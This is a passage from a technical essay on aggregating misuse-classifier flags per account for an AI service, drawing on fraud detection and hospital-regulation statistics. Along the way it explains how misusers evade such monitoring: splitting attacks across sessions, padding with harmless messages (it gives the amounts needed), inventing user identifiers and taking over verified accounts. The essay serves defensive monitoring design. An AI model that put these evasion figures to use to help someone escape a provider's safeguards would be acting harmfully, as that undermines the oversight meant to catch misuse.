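Plain sums are the least suitable rule for long histories. They have the same problem as lifetime flag totals, but worse, because every message adds to the sum, even if its score is far too low to be flagged. Suppose the invented service's classifier gives harmless messages an average score of 0.01 and harmful ones an average of 0.5. A month's sum is then about 50 for a heavy account and about 25 for a misusing account. Any threshold low enough to catch the typical misuser would also produce an alert for practically all of the 10,000 heavy accounts.

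Unlike a maximum, a sum lets many weak signals add up. Splunk's risk scores use addition for this reason, and its default rule limits false positives by adding up only 24 hours of scores. Another way to limit them is to subtract what a normal message would contribute from each message's score and reset the total when it falls to zero. A sum also depends on volume, so it tends to miss a single very serious request from an account that sends little else.

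Adding only the $k$ highest scores limits how much ordinary messages can contribute. With $k=1$ this is the maximum, and with $k=n$ it is the full sum. If every score is 0 or 1, a total of $k$ means at least $k$ flagged messages, so the count rule is also a special case. A new message changes the total only if its score exceeds one of the current top $k$, which becomes rarer as the history grows. A heavy account in the invented service sends another 55,000 harmless messages in the eleven months after its first month. If their scores behave like independent draws from one distribution, only about 50 of them will enter the top 20. The total still rises, but far more slowly than a full sum.

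Such a rule can fail when the evidence is spread over more than $k$ messages, or when other messages fill the $k$ places. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related method in which a detector keeps only the most suspicious fragments from many sessions and gives them to a language model to judge. In the paper's tests, a model given the full log of prompts lost about half its recall on attacks that were visible only across sessions.

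### Unions of capabilities

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman built for attacks spread over separate sessions, drops the single suspicion score altogether. Experts first list the components that an attack needs. For phishing these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session $j$, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and fills in a vector $v_j$ with a 1 for every listed capability that the session demonstrated and a 0 for the rest. Magnet then combines the vectors with a bitwise OR,

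$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_m,$$

so an entry in $V$ is 1 if any session had a 1 there. An alert follows when $V$ contains a chosen fraction of the components of any one attack. A reviewer then learns which components the user has collected, which is more useful than a bare number.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judges each session alone and with one that keeps the 20 most suspicious messages, based on the method in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*. The test had 336 scenarios, balanced between attacks and benign use. The published percentages fit an even split of 168 and 168 exactly, which makes it possible to work out the counts:

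| Detector | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helps. The evidence for choosing the union over the top 20 is much weaker, because the union detected five more attacks and produced one fewer false positive.

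A second experiment repeated the messages of one attack session up to 25 times to crowd the real evidence out of the top 20. The top-20 detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, though it had risen to 71% at 15 repetitions. Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, with a low of 62%. Repetition can't remove anything from a union, so Magnet's recall should not have fallen. The drop of up to 11 points presumably occurred because the language model produces different results for the same material from one run to the next, so smaller differences in this experiment probably mean little.

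A union never shrinks, so a benign user who stays with the service can only move towards an alert. Benign sessions can add to the inventory, although Isak and Dressman write that they add nothing. Their own examples of capabilities include a "credential capture form" and "email-sending code", and a web developer will build both sooner or later. Both would count even if the extraction model made no mistakes.

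The false-positive rate depends heavily on how quickly harmless accounts accumulate such components. Suppose the invented service uses a union rule for an attack with five components and alerts at three. Each component appears in 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently of the others. At 25 messages per session, a regular account has 12 sessions a month and a 0.2% chance of a false alert in its first month. After a year that chance is 53%. A heavy account has 200 sessions a month and reaches 74% in the first month. Real components would probably be less independent, because most users never write any code and a few write login forms every day. False alerts would then fall almost entirely on the second group, whose accounts would be nearly certain to trigger one.

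The Magnet experiments don't measure how the aggregation rule changes the false-positive rate. Isak and Dressman added benign sessions only to attack scenarios, to find out whether harmless traffic could hide an attack. The added sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. A test for false positives would add hundreds of sessions to the histories of honest developers and count the alerts.

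One remedy is to let capabilities expire. Mishra and colleagues use a signal that tracks how much a conversation has revealed about each person or organisation. Like a union, it can never fall if the system only adds entries. For very long sessions, they recommend letting old entries fade so that the signal reflects recent disclosures. Expiry suits Magnet less well, because an attacker who obtained a working phishing page in March still has it in September. A provider would have to decide how long an old component should count against someone, given that a patient attacker can wait for it to expire.

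### Why a learned rule can behave differently

All of these rules are fixed formulas applied to scores that already exist. The money-laundering models of Lim and colleagues learn the scores and the way of combining them together, from examples of whole accounts. In TRACK, their main model, a small neural network turns each transaction $e$ into a list of features $h_e$. For each feature $j$ the model takes the highest value in the account, and then it forms a weighted sum:

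$$z_j = \max_e h_e[j], \qquad S = b + \sum_j \beta_j z_j.$$

Different transactions can supply different features, so a suspicious account does not need one transaction that gives everything away.

Lim and colleagues tested how adding transactions to harmless accounts affected TRACK and three simpler models. One took the highest score of any single transaction, one averaged the transactions before the network processed them, and one averaged them afterward. False positives stayed low only for TRACK and the model that took the highest score. The scores of the two averaging models changed more, sometimes considerably, when a fuller history replaced a handful of transactions, so averaging does not guarantee a stable false-positive rate.

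The averaging models also lost evidence when Lim and colleagues added ordinary transactions to suspicious accounts. The model that averaged beforehand deteriorated sharply on two datasets, and both averaging models were much weaker on a third. But taking the maximum can do worse than taking the mean. On one simulated dataset, the plain maximum reached an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks suspicious accounts above others) of 0.53, compared with 0.82 for the mean and 0.93 for TRACK.

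The flat false-positive curves are consistent with the arithmetic of the previous section. Under the plain maximum, an extra transaction can never lower an account's score, so the false-positive rate can't fall as the visible history grows, but it can rise too slowly to notice. If one harmless transaction in a million passes the threshold, an account with 128 harmless transactions has only about a 0.01% chance of being flagged. Training on whole accounts pushes towards such a low rate. Each time one transaction gives a large harmless account a high score, the training procedure lowers the scores of similar transactions, and this correction can happen most often with large accounts. Training on single messages doesn't provide this feedback.

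TRACK can also reduce false positives because some of the weights $\beta_j$ can be negative. A transaction that raises a feature with a negative weight lowers the account's score, so ordinary activity can count as evidence of innocence. A regular monthly salary payment might have this effect.

The models' inputs for each transaction also include information about the account, such as how unusual the amount is for it, how many transfers came before and how old the account is. A million-dollar payment can therefore look normal for a large company and strange for a student, which breaks the formula's assumption that every account has the same $p$. These inputs also weaken the test somewhat, because Lim and colleagues hid transactions from the models but probably calculated the inputs for the remaining ones from the full history. If so, the inputs for an account with only one visible transaction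 still reflected its true size, so the test did not reproduce an account that starts small and grows.

The formula may likewise not apply to a model that revises its assessment as it reads a conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a scam detector that keeps a running summary instead of a running total. The detector wrongly flagged four of 150 harmless conversations. Those four were 6 to 9 turns long, and it flagged none of the longest harmless conversations. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that false positives accumulate with length.

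Designers can also try to train a scorer not to rely on conversation length. Mishra and colleagues penalised their learned scorer during training whenever its internal state indicated how far the conversation had progressed. It then flagged 0.8% of the harmless sessions, compared with 45% without the penalty. But all of these sessions had eight user turns, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the scorer would stay as accurate over eighty turns.

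A probe can fail on prompts longer than those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues tested a Gemini probe that uses attention, a learned weighted average that can concentrate on a few tokens. After training on short prompts, it flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the long attacks. After they added long prompts to the training data, it missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The same architecture could handle both lengths once it was trained on long prompts, but including them made training 22 times as expensive.

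## Thresholds that depend on account size

If every account needs the same number of flags to trigger an alert, someone who sends 20 messages a month is allowed as many flags as someone who sends 5,000. The natural remedy is to estimate how many false flags a benign account of each size would collect, and to alert only when an account has far more than that.

If the classifier flags harmless messages at rate $p$, a benign account with $n$ messages collects $E = np$ false flags on average. When flags are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it collects $k$ or more:

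$$\Pr(X \ge k) = 1 - e^{-E}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{E^i}{i!}.$$

The provider chooses the highest false-positive rate it will accept. Each account's threshold is then the smallest $k$ that keeps this probability within the limit. With a limit of 0.05% a month, the invented service gets these thresholds:

| Benign accounts in the invented service | Expected false flags | Flags needed | False-positive rate | False positives |
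|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 900,000 light | 0.002 | 2 | 0.0002% | 1.8 |
| 90,000 regular | 0.03 | 2 | 0.044% | 39.7 |
| 10,000 heavy | 0.5 | 5 | 0.017% | 1.7 |

That makes about 43 false positives a month. All 100 misusing accounts, with about 25 flags each, still trigger alerts, so 70% of alerts concern real misuse.

The three groups' rates are all under the limit but far from equal, because flags come in whole numbers. Manktelow and Seaton (2012) point out in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* that the chance of a false alarm can't be set exactly when the data are counts. A light account has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm if one flag triggers an alert and a 0.0002% chance if it takes two, and no threshold gives a rate in between. Under the 0.05% limit, the threshold is two flags for any account that sends between 6 and 319 messages. Regular accounts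 send 300, close to the top of that range, so they produce nearly all the false positives.

### The cost in missed misuse

The invented service's usual misusers are easy to catch because they send 50 harmful messages each. Someone who needs only four is a harder test:

| Flags needed in the invented service | False positives | Four-message misuser caught in a light account | Caught in a heavy account |
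|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 for everyone | 943 | 69% | 79% |
| 3 for everyone | 144 | 31% | 48% |
| 4 for everyone | 18 | 6% | 20% |
| 2 light, 2 regular, 5 heavy | 43 | 69% | 5% |

Requiring four flags from every account produces only 18 false positives, fewer than the volume-adjusted rule. The volume-adjusted rule stays sensitive to misuse in small accounts, but it rarely detects brief misuse in large ones. Four harmful messages can produce at most four flags, so a heavy account reaches its threshold of five only if a harmless message is also flagged. A heavy account would have to send about ten harmful messages before the chance of an alert reached 70%.

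Whether this is a good trade-off depends on which accounts are misused. Attackers who open new accounts mostly start with little history, which favours the adjusted rule. But those who take over a busy company's account also get its larger allowance.

A provider can recover some of the lost recall by also counting flags over shorter periods. A heavy account sends about 167 messages a day, few enough that the daily threshold can be two flags. Adding this daily rule would catch 69% of misusers who send all four of their misuse messages in one day. It would also add about 40 false positives a month and raise a heavy user's risk of being wrongly flagged to 0.4%, eight times the limit.

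### When flags cluster

Real flags cluster on particular accounts, so the Poisson calculation sets thresholds too low. The beta-binomial model replaces it with

$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+a,\; n-k+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function and $a$, $b$ and the correlation $\rho$ are as before. The provider adds up the probabilities from $k$ upwards and again picks the smallest $k$ within the limit.

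| Flags needed in the invented service | Light | Regular | Heavy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent flags | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| $\rho = 0.001$ | 2 | 4 | about 23 |
| $\rho = 0.01$ | 2 | 8 | about 100 |

The correlation greatly changes the threshold for heavy accounts but doesn't affect the one for light accounts. If $\rho$ is 0.01 but the provider keeps the thresholds of 2, 2 and 5, it gets about 900 false positives instead of 43. If it corrects the thresholds, it will almost certainly miss someone who sends 50 harmful messages from a heavy account. The number of flags is then a poor way to find misuse in heavy accounts, and the provider would do better to score smaller units or use another kind of evidence.

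### Funnel plots

Health regulators have the same problem, because hospitals differ greatly in how many patients they treat. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe the methods that regulators in England developed for it. One is the *funnel plot*, a chart with a point for each hospital. The horizontal axis shows the hospital's volume, often as its expected number of deaths $E$, and the vertical axis shows the ratio of observed to expected deaths. A flat line marks the standard $t$, which is 1 for this ratio, and two pairs of curves mark the limits

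$$t \pm k s_0, \qquad s_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}},$$

with $k$ equal to 2 or 3. The curves are wide for small hospitals and close in as volume grows, which gives the plot its name. In one example, the regulators compared changes in the rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, at 168 hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts were outside the inner limits, against about eight expected by chance, and three were outside the outer ones.

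Copying these curves for accounts would give poor thresholds at both ends of the funnel. A light account in the invented service has an expected count of 0.002 false flags, so a single flag puts it 22 standard deviations above expectation, yet about 1,800 benign light accounts get one each month. A limit of three standard deviations would set the threshold at one flag for light and regular accounts and three for heavy ones, and would produce about 4,600 false positives. For counts this small, a provider needs the exact tail probability. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also give an exact version for small counts, but it includes only half the probability of the observed number. It would give the same thresholds of 2, 2 and 5 here, but for some account sizes the true false-positive rate could reach nearly twice the stated limit.

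At the narrow end, where volumes are very large, the curves are too strict. Suppose the invented service signs up a company that sends ten million harmless messages a month through one account. At 1 false flag per 10,000 messages, the account should get about 1,000 a month, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the company's line of work raises the rate to 1.2 per 10,000, the account will get about 1,200, which is more than six standard deviations above the expected number. An excess that large is unlikely to be chance, but here it comes from the type of work and isn't evidence of misuse.

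Spiegelhalter and colleagues handle this by treating some variation between hospitals as normal. Their preferred version widens the limits to

$$t \pm k\sqrt{s_0^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary differences between hospitals. However large the volume, the limits never get closer to the standard than $k\tau$. If benign accounts' true flag rates typically vary by 30% of the average, the company above is less than one standard deviation from normal. The alternative is to multiply $s_0$ by a constant, which widens the funnel everywhere. The choice mattered for Mid Staffordshire, a trust where a later investigation found sustained excess mortality. On emergency deaths in the third quarter of 2006, it was outside the 99.8% limits under the additive version but inside them under the multiplicative one.

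Bad hospitals can also inflate the estimate of normal variation, which makes them harder to detect. To prevent this, the regulators first *Winsorized* the scores, which means replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme values. For example, the top tenth of scores can be set to the 90th percentile and the bottom tenth to the 10th. A provider estimating $\rho$ or $\tau$ from accounts that may include undetected misusers has the same reason to Winsorize. If flags are rare, though, the top tenth of accounts would include every account with a flag, so the provider would have to adjust a far smaller share.

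Whether a borderline case is flagged depends on the statistical model. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods that allow for extra variation, using data from 88 hospitals that perform a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The methods identified seven outliers in total but agreed on only two. Intensive care units inside the funnel can also still differ systematically in mortality, according to *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch units from 2013 to 2023. Similarly, a score below the threshold is only weak evidence that a heavily used account is free of misuse.

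### Shrinkage

*Empirical-Bayes shrinkage* estimates each account's own flag rate by mixing what the account has done with what accounts generally do. For the beta-binomial model, an account with $x$ flags in $n$ messages has the estimated rate

$$\frac{x+a}{n+a+b}.$$

The method is "empirical" because the provider estimates $a$ and $b$ from all its accounts. It works like adding $a+b$ imaginary messages, flagged at the average rate, to every account. With $\rho = 0.01$, that is 99 messages.

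In the invented service, accounts with one flag in 20 messages, 15 in 300 and 250 in 5,000 all have a raw rate of 5%, but their shrunken estimates are 0.8%, 3.8% and 4.9%. Shrinkage therefore fixes the main problem with thresholds on a plain average, which is that they produced about 1,800 false positives from light accounts with a single flag. If the service alerted whenever the shrunken rate passed 2%, an alert would take 3 flags on a light account, 8 on a regular one and 102 on a heavy one. These numbers are close to the thresholds in the last row of the clustering table.

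The same model can give a probability instead of a single estimate. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* recommends calculating, for example, the probability that a hospital's true death rate for heart surgery was above 3.33% last year. Similarly, a light account with one flag has about a 9% chance of having a true flag rate above 2%. Even a high true flag rate does not establish misuse, since an honest penetration tester may have one.

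Shrinkage also helps when a provider compares an account with its own past. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a trust in Taunton and Somerset that had 37 MRSA cases one year and 23 the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second, lucky year, and the trust missed them in each of the next three years, with about 40 cases a year. An account with an unusually quiet first month could similarly get an unfairly low baseline, and pulling that baseline towards the average reduces this risk.

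However, shrinking towards the wrong average can be a serious mistake. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) criticises the model behind Hospital Compare, which rated American hospitals, for predicting that a hospital with little data is about average. Small hospitals tend to have higher death rates, and this was clear in the model's own data. Shrinking every new account towards the average of all accounts would make the same error if attackers favour new accounts. It would be safer to shrink each account towards the average for accounts of similar size and age, though the provider would need enough confirmed cases to learn how those groups differ.

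### Padding and the Digital Services Act

Any rule that gives large accounts a bigger allowance rewards a misuser for sending extra harmless traffic. How much traffic it takes varies greatly. Take a misuser in the invented service with 50 harmful messages and 25 flags:

- If the service alerts when 5% of messages are flagged, about 450 harmless messages are enough to hide the misuse.
- Under the Poisson thresholds, an even chance of escaping takes roughly half a million. The variation that chance can explain grows only with the square root of volume.
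- Under the beta-binomial thresholds with $\rho = 0.01$, about 1,100 are enough.

The last figure is a concern because it means the correction for clustering brings back most of the weakness of a proportion. A threshold that allows for honest users whose work is flagged unusually often also lets through a misuser who pads their traffic until it is flagged at the same rate.

Padding can't lower an absolute count of flags, and may even add a false flag or two, but heavy users get most of the false alerts. A provider can keep the volume-adjusted thresholds and also alert on any account that reaches, say, 20 flags. In the invented service with $\rho = 0.01$, this would add about 70 false positives a month, nearly all from heavy accounts, and would catch about 94% of the misusers who hide 50 harmful messages in a heavy account.

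European law makes some companies consider both measures. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning. Under Article 23(3), the platform must decide case by case and consider at least four things:

- the absolute number of illegal items in a given period
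- their proportion of everything the user provided in that period
- how serious the misuse and its consequences are
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

The article sets no weights or numerical thresholds. It also governs the decision to suspend, so it leaves platforms free to choose which accounts to review.

Article 23 probably doesn't cover most AI providers' monitoring. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and a private chatbot conversation isn't disseminated to the public. Small companies are exempt unless the European Commission has designated their platform as very large. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, but Article 23 applies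 to platforms and does not mention search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call ChatGPT a "hybrid service", the Commission's term, and consider it an open question whether the chat function will get its own designation. An AI service with a public gallery of its users' images could count as a platform, unless the gallery is only a minor feature.

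Even where the article doesn't apply, a provider could use its list when deciding what to show a reviewer.

### One account for thousands of people

No threshold works well for an account that serves an organisation. Suppose the company with ten million messages has 20,000 users, who send 500 messages each. If one of them misuses the service and collects 25 flags, the company's total rises by less than one standard deviation. A threshold low enough to detect that rise would constantly produce false alerts about the company.

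If the provider has identifiers for individual end users, it can solve this problem by applying the threshold to each person instead of the whole account. Each person in the example averages 0.05 false flags a month, so meeting the 0.05% limit requires a threshold of three flags, and the misuser's 25 are far above it. If flags are independent, the provider should expect less than one false positive a month among all 20,000 people.

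OpenAI recommends such identifiers but doesn't require them. The customer sends a stable code for each person with every request. OpenAI advises hashing the person's email address or internal user ID, which produces a code that doesn't directly reveal who they are. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces for text, images and live speech, so the customer has to send the same code through each of them. If the codes differ, one person's flags are split across separate histories, each of which may stay under the threshold.

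The provider also has to trust the customer to assign the codes honestly. A malicious customer could invent a new code for every request, so that 50 harmful messages would produce 25 users with one flag each. An honest customer can cause a milder version of this problem by letting a blocked person sign up again, which OpenAI asks customers to prevent. A provider should therefore keep a score for the organisation as well. That score could include how many of the customer's users have any flags, since it would be very unusual for an ordinary business to have nearly all its users send only one message and half of them be flagged.

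### Separate thresholds for verified professionals

Adjusting for volume assumes that accounts of the same size should have about the same number of flags. A pilot study of patient death rates is a warning against relying on that. It examined whether monitoring those rates could catch another doctor like Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that, with only rudimentary adjustment for differences between patients, many doctors would have triggered an alarm for blameless reasons such as looking after elderly people in care homes.

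The penetration testers in the earlier example are in the same position as those doctors. The invented service had 1,000 such regular accounts, and 1% of their harmless messages were flagged. With the regular threshold of two flags, about 800 of these accounts would get a false alert every month. Suppose the provider verifies their profession and sets their threshold from their own flag rate, an average of three false flags per account. The 0.05% limit then puts the threshold at 11, and less than one account a month would get a false alert.

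The higher threshold also protects misusers in the group. Someone with four harmful messages now has less than a 1% chance of being caught, and the chance reaches 50% at about 15 harmful messages. This gives misusers a reason to steal a verified account or obtain one by fraud, so the provider has to check applicants and watch for signs of account takeover.

The provider can limit the damage by raising the threshold only for the kind of flag that the person's work explains. A verified penetration tester would have a threshold of 11 flags for hacking but the ordinary two for biological weapons. OpenAI already runs a special access programme for the life sciences, which gives approved users a less restricted version of its services. The programme changes what the model will do for its members, but a provider could use the same vetting to group accounts for separate alert thresholds.

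## Base rates counted per account

A new customer and a verified penetration tester with the same number of flags may not be equally suspicious, because misuse may be more common in one group than in the other. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of this effect. If a share $\pi$ of units misuse the service, and alerts have recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

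$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all units that misuse the service and trigger an alert, and the bottom is the share that trigger one for any reason. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how likely someone with a positive test is to have the disease, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. Written as odds, it separates the quality of the detector from the rarity of misuse:

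$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The ratio $r/f$ is the number of times likelier a misusing unit is than a benign one to trigger an alert. For the invented service, it depends heavily on what the provider counts:

| Invented service, any-flag rule | Counted by message | Counted by account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
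| Recall | 50% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.84% |
| Ratio $r/f$ | 5,000 | 119 |
| Precision | 21% | 1.2% |

Precision is lower when counted by account because the much higher false-positive rate outweighs the gains from a base rate and recall that are both about twice as high. Merging the flags by account combines, on average, 25 correct flags into each correct entry but only 1.13 false flags into each false entry, so the odds that an entry is correct fall by a factor of $25/1.13$, or about 22.

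### Why one base rate does not give the other

Let $\bar n$ be the average number of messages per account and $\bar h$ the average number of harmful messages per misusing account. Then

$$\pi_{\text{account}} = \pi_{\text{message}}\times\frac{\bar n}{\bar h}.$$

A provider knows $\bar n$ from its logs. It usually doesn't know $\bar h$, because that would require finding all the misusers and reading everything they sent. The invented service has 5,000 harmful messages a month, and different numbers of people could have sent them:

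| Senders of the 5,000 harmful messages in the invented service | Account base rate | Message precision | Account recall | Account precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 accounts, 500 each | 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 100 accounts, 50 each | 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 accounts, 5 each | 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 97% | 10% |
| 5,000 accounts, 1 each | 1 in 200 | 21% | 50% | 23% |

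These four services look the same when only messages are counted. The number of messages per account also affects the base rate per account. In the banking data of Lim and colleagues, 0.31% of transactions and 2.1% of accounts were flagged in a real network. A simulated network had a lower share of flagged transactions (0.16%) but a higher share of flagged accounts (13%), mainly because its accounts made far more transactions each.

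OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes both kinds of estimate for ChatGPT. The estimates concern mental health, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse.

| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thinking (definitions differ) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
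| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The last two rows have the same share of users but different shares of messages. Part of the difference may come from the definitions. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The comparison is cleaner for emotional attachment. Its user rate is five times its message rate, so if both figures cover the same week, the number of such messages an affected user sends is about a fifth of an average user's total messages. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, an affected user would send about seven showing emotional attachment. For psychosis and mania the ratio is seven, but the 0.01% message rate is so coarse that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. OpenAI warns that for conditions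 this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

### Stating the period and the kind of harm

A base rate also needs a time period. If 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week.

The same uncertainty applies to misuse. The invented service's yearly base rate is still 1 in 10,000 if it has the same 100 misusers all year, but about 1 in 830 if 100 new ones replace them every month. Error rates have to cover the same period as the base rate. A provider that combined the yearly figure of 1 in 830 with the any-flag rule's monthly false-positive rate would expect a precision of about 12.5%, ten times the correct monthly figure.

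Rates for different kinds of harm can't be added to get the share of users involved in any of them, because some users belong to more than one category. The three user rates in OpenAI's table sum to 0.37%, but the share in at least one category could be as low as 0.15%. A provider that scores fraud, hacking and biological weapons separately needs a base rate for each. It also has to decide in advance whether an alert for biological weapons counts as correct if the activity turns out to be spam.

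The number of misusing accounts can differ from the number of attackers. One attacker with 50 accounts adds 50 to the account total, though an investigator might treat them all as one case. A provider could reasonably count accounts or attackers, as long as it uses the same unit for the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate.

### Auditing accounts that raised no alert

Alerts include false positives and leave out misuse the detector missed, so the number of alerts is not an estimate of the base rate. A provider can learn about the missed cases by reviewing a random sample of accounts that raised no alert.

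Such an audit will often find no misuse, but that result still limits how high the rate could plausibly be. If a share $q$ of these accounts misuse the service, the chance that $n$ random audits find no misuse is $(1-q)^n$. That chance drops below 5% once $q$ is larger than about $3/n$, so after $n$ clean audits the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is at most $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

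The limit is loose when misuse is rare. In the invented service, 3,000 clean audits would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 undetected misusers, which is ten times the actual number. Lowering the limit to 100 would take about 30,000 audits. The rule also requires reviewers to recognise every case of misuse they audit. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

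Anthropic recently had to do a retrospective search of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. A Claude model later searched everything those people had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

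Zero misusers among 50,000 people would put the base rate below about 1 in 17,000, but only if the search missed nobody and the transcripts that staff didn't read contained no misuse. By the rule of three, even with 30 clean test transcripts, as many as one in ten of the 378 could have been concerning. Those transcripts deserve some suspicion, because Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a job testing safeguards would have been enough. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary customers, who use the models for different purposes.

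An audit finds more misusers if it samples suspicious accounts more heavily. Suppose that the 100 misusers of the invented service send only four harmful messages each, from light accounts, and that an alert takes three flags. The service then misses about 69 of them. A random audit of 3,000 accounts without alerts would find 0.2 misusers on average, so it would most likely find none. But about 62 of the missed misusers have one or two flags, and only about 8,250 benign accounts do. Auditing 3,000 accounts from this group would find about 23 misusers, and scaling up that count would give a good estimate of the group's total. About six misusers have no flags, so the provider should also audit some unflagged accounts, although it would need a very large sample to find any of these misusers.

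Pinterest uses a more flexible version of this method to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item the sampling weight

$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C$ is its number of views and $s$ is a risk score from an existing classifier. In production, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the system favours widely seen and suspicious items. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that items with a very low score still have some chance of selection. The estimate then divides each sampled item by its probability of selection, so favouring risky content doesn't bias the result. For accounts, $s$ could be the aggregated misuse score, and $\nu$ could be zero if the provider wants the share of accounts instead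 of the share of messages.

Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items, so false positives are a problem again. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violating, about half of its positives are false. Human reviewers can also produce false positives. If those auditing the invented service wrongly judged 1 in 1,000 benign accounts to be misusers, scaling up their results would add about 1,000 accounts to the estimated number of misusers.

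### Correcting for an imperfect detector

If a provider knows its detector's error rates, it can try to work backwards from the share of accounts that trigger an alert. That share is $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, and solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it. For the invented service with the any-flag rule, $q$ is 0.849%, $f$ is 0.839% and $r$ is almost 1, so the formula correctly gives 1 in 10,000.

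This correction would be useless for the invented service. If the provider believed $f$ was 0.83%, it would estimate 194 misusers, and if it believed 0.85%, about minus eight. An error of 0.01 percentage points amounts to 100 accounts, which is the total number of misusers. To get the standard error of $f$ down to that size, the provider would need about 830,000 accounts known to be benign. Even if it knew $f$ exactly, the number of false positives would vary by about 80 accounts from month to month by chance alone.

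Edwards and colleagues illustrate the correction with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, among whom HIV was much more common than misuse is in the invented service. Of 225 participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's false-positive rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 people without HIV. A second false positive would have pushed the corrected estimate below zero.

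Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are a common problem with this method. They also object that it treats the test's error rates as known. That objection applies to the simplest version, since Rogan and Gladen also gave a variance formula that allows for estimated error rates. Providers should use the version with this formula because it shows when the data are too weak to support an estimate.

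The error rates must also refer to the same unit as the alerts. If the invented service combined its account alert rate with the classifier's error rates for messages, it would estimate about 16,800 misusers instead of 100. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that judges the work of transaction agents, had a milder version of this problem. It measured the judge's recall by pattern of failure but the judge's reported failure rate by turn, so it treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. It also notes that when a judge reports no failures, correcting that zero cannot recover the true rate.

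One remedy is to apply the correction only where positive cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes, where the population rate is close to one in a thousand. It corrects for classifier errors only among reports selected by an earlier step, where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher. For misuse, the natural group is the accounts with alerts. If the invented service waits for three flags, reviewers can examine all 244 alerts and find the 100 real misusers among them without knowing $f$. The provider can then use its audits to estimate how many misusers it missed and add that number to the count.

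### Why ban counts mislead

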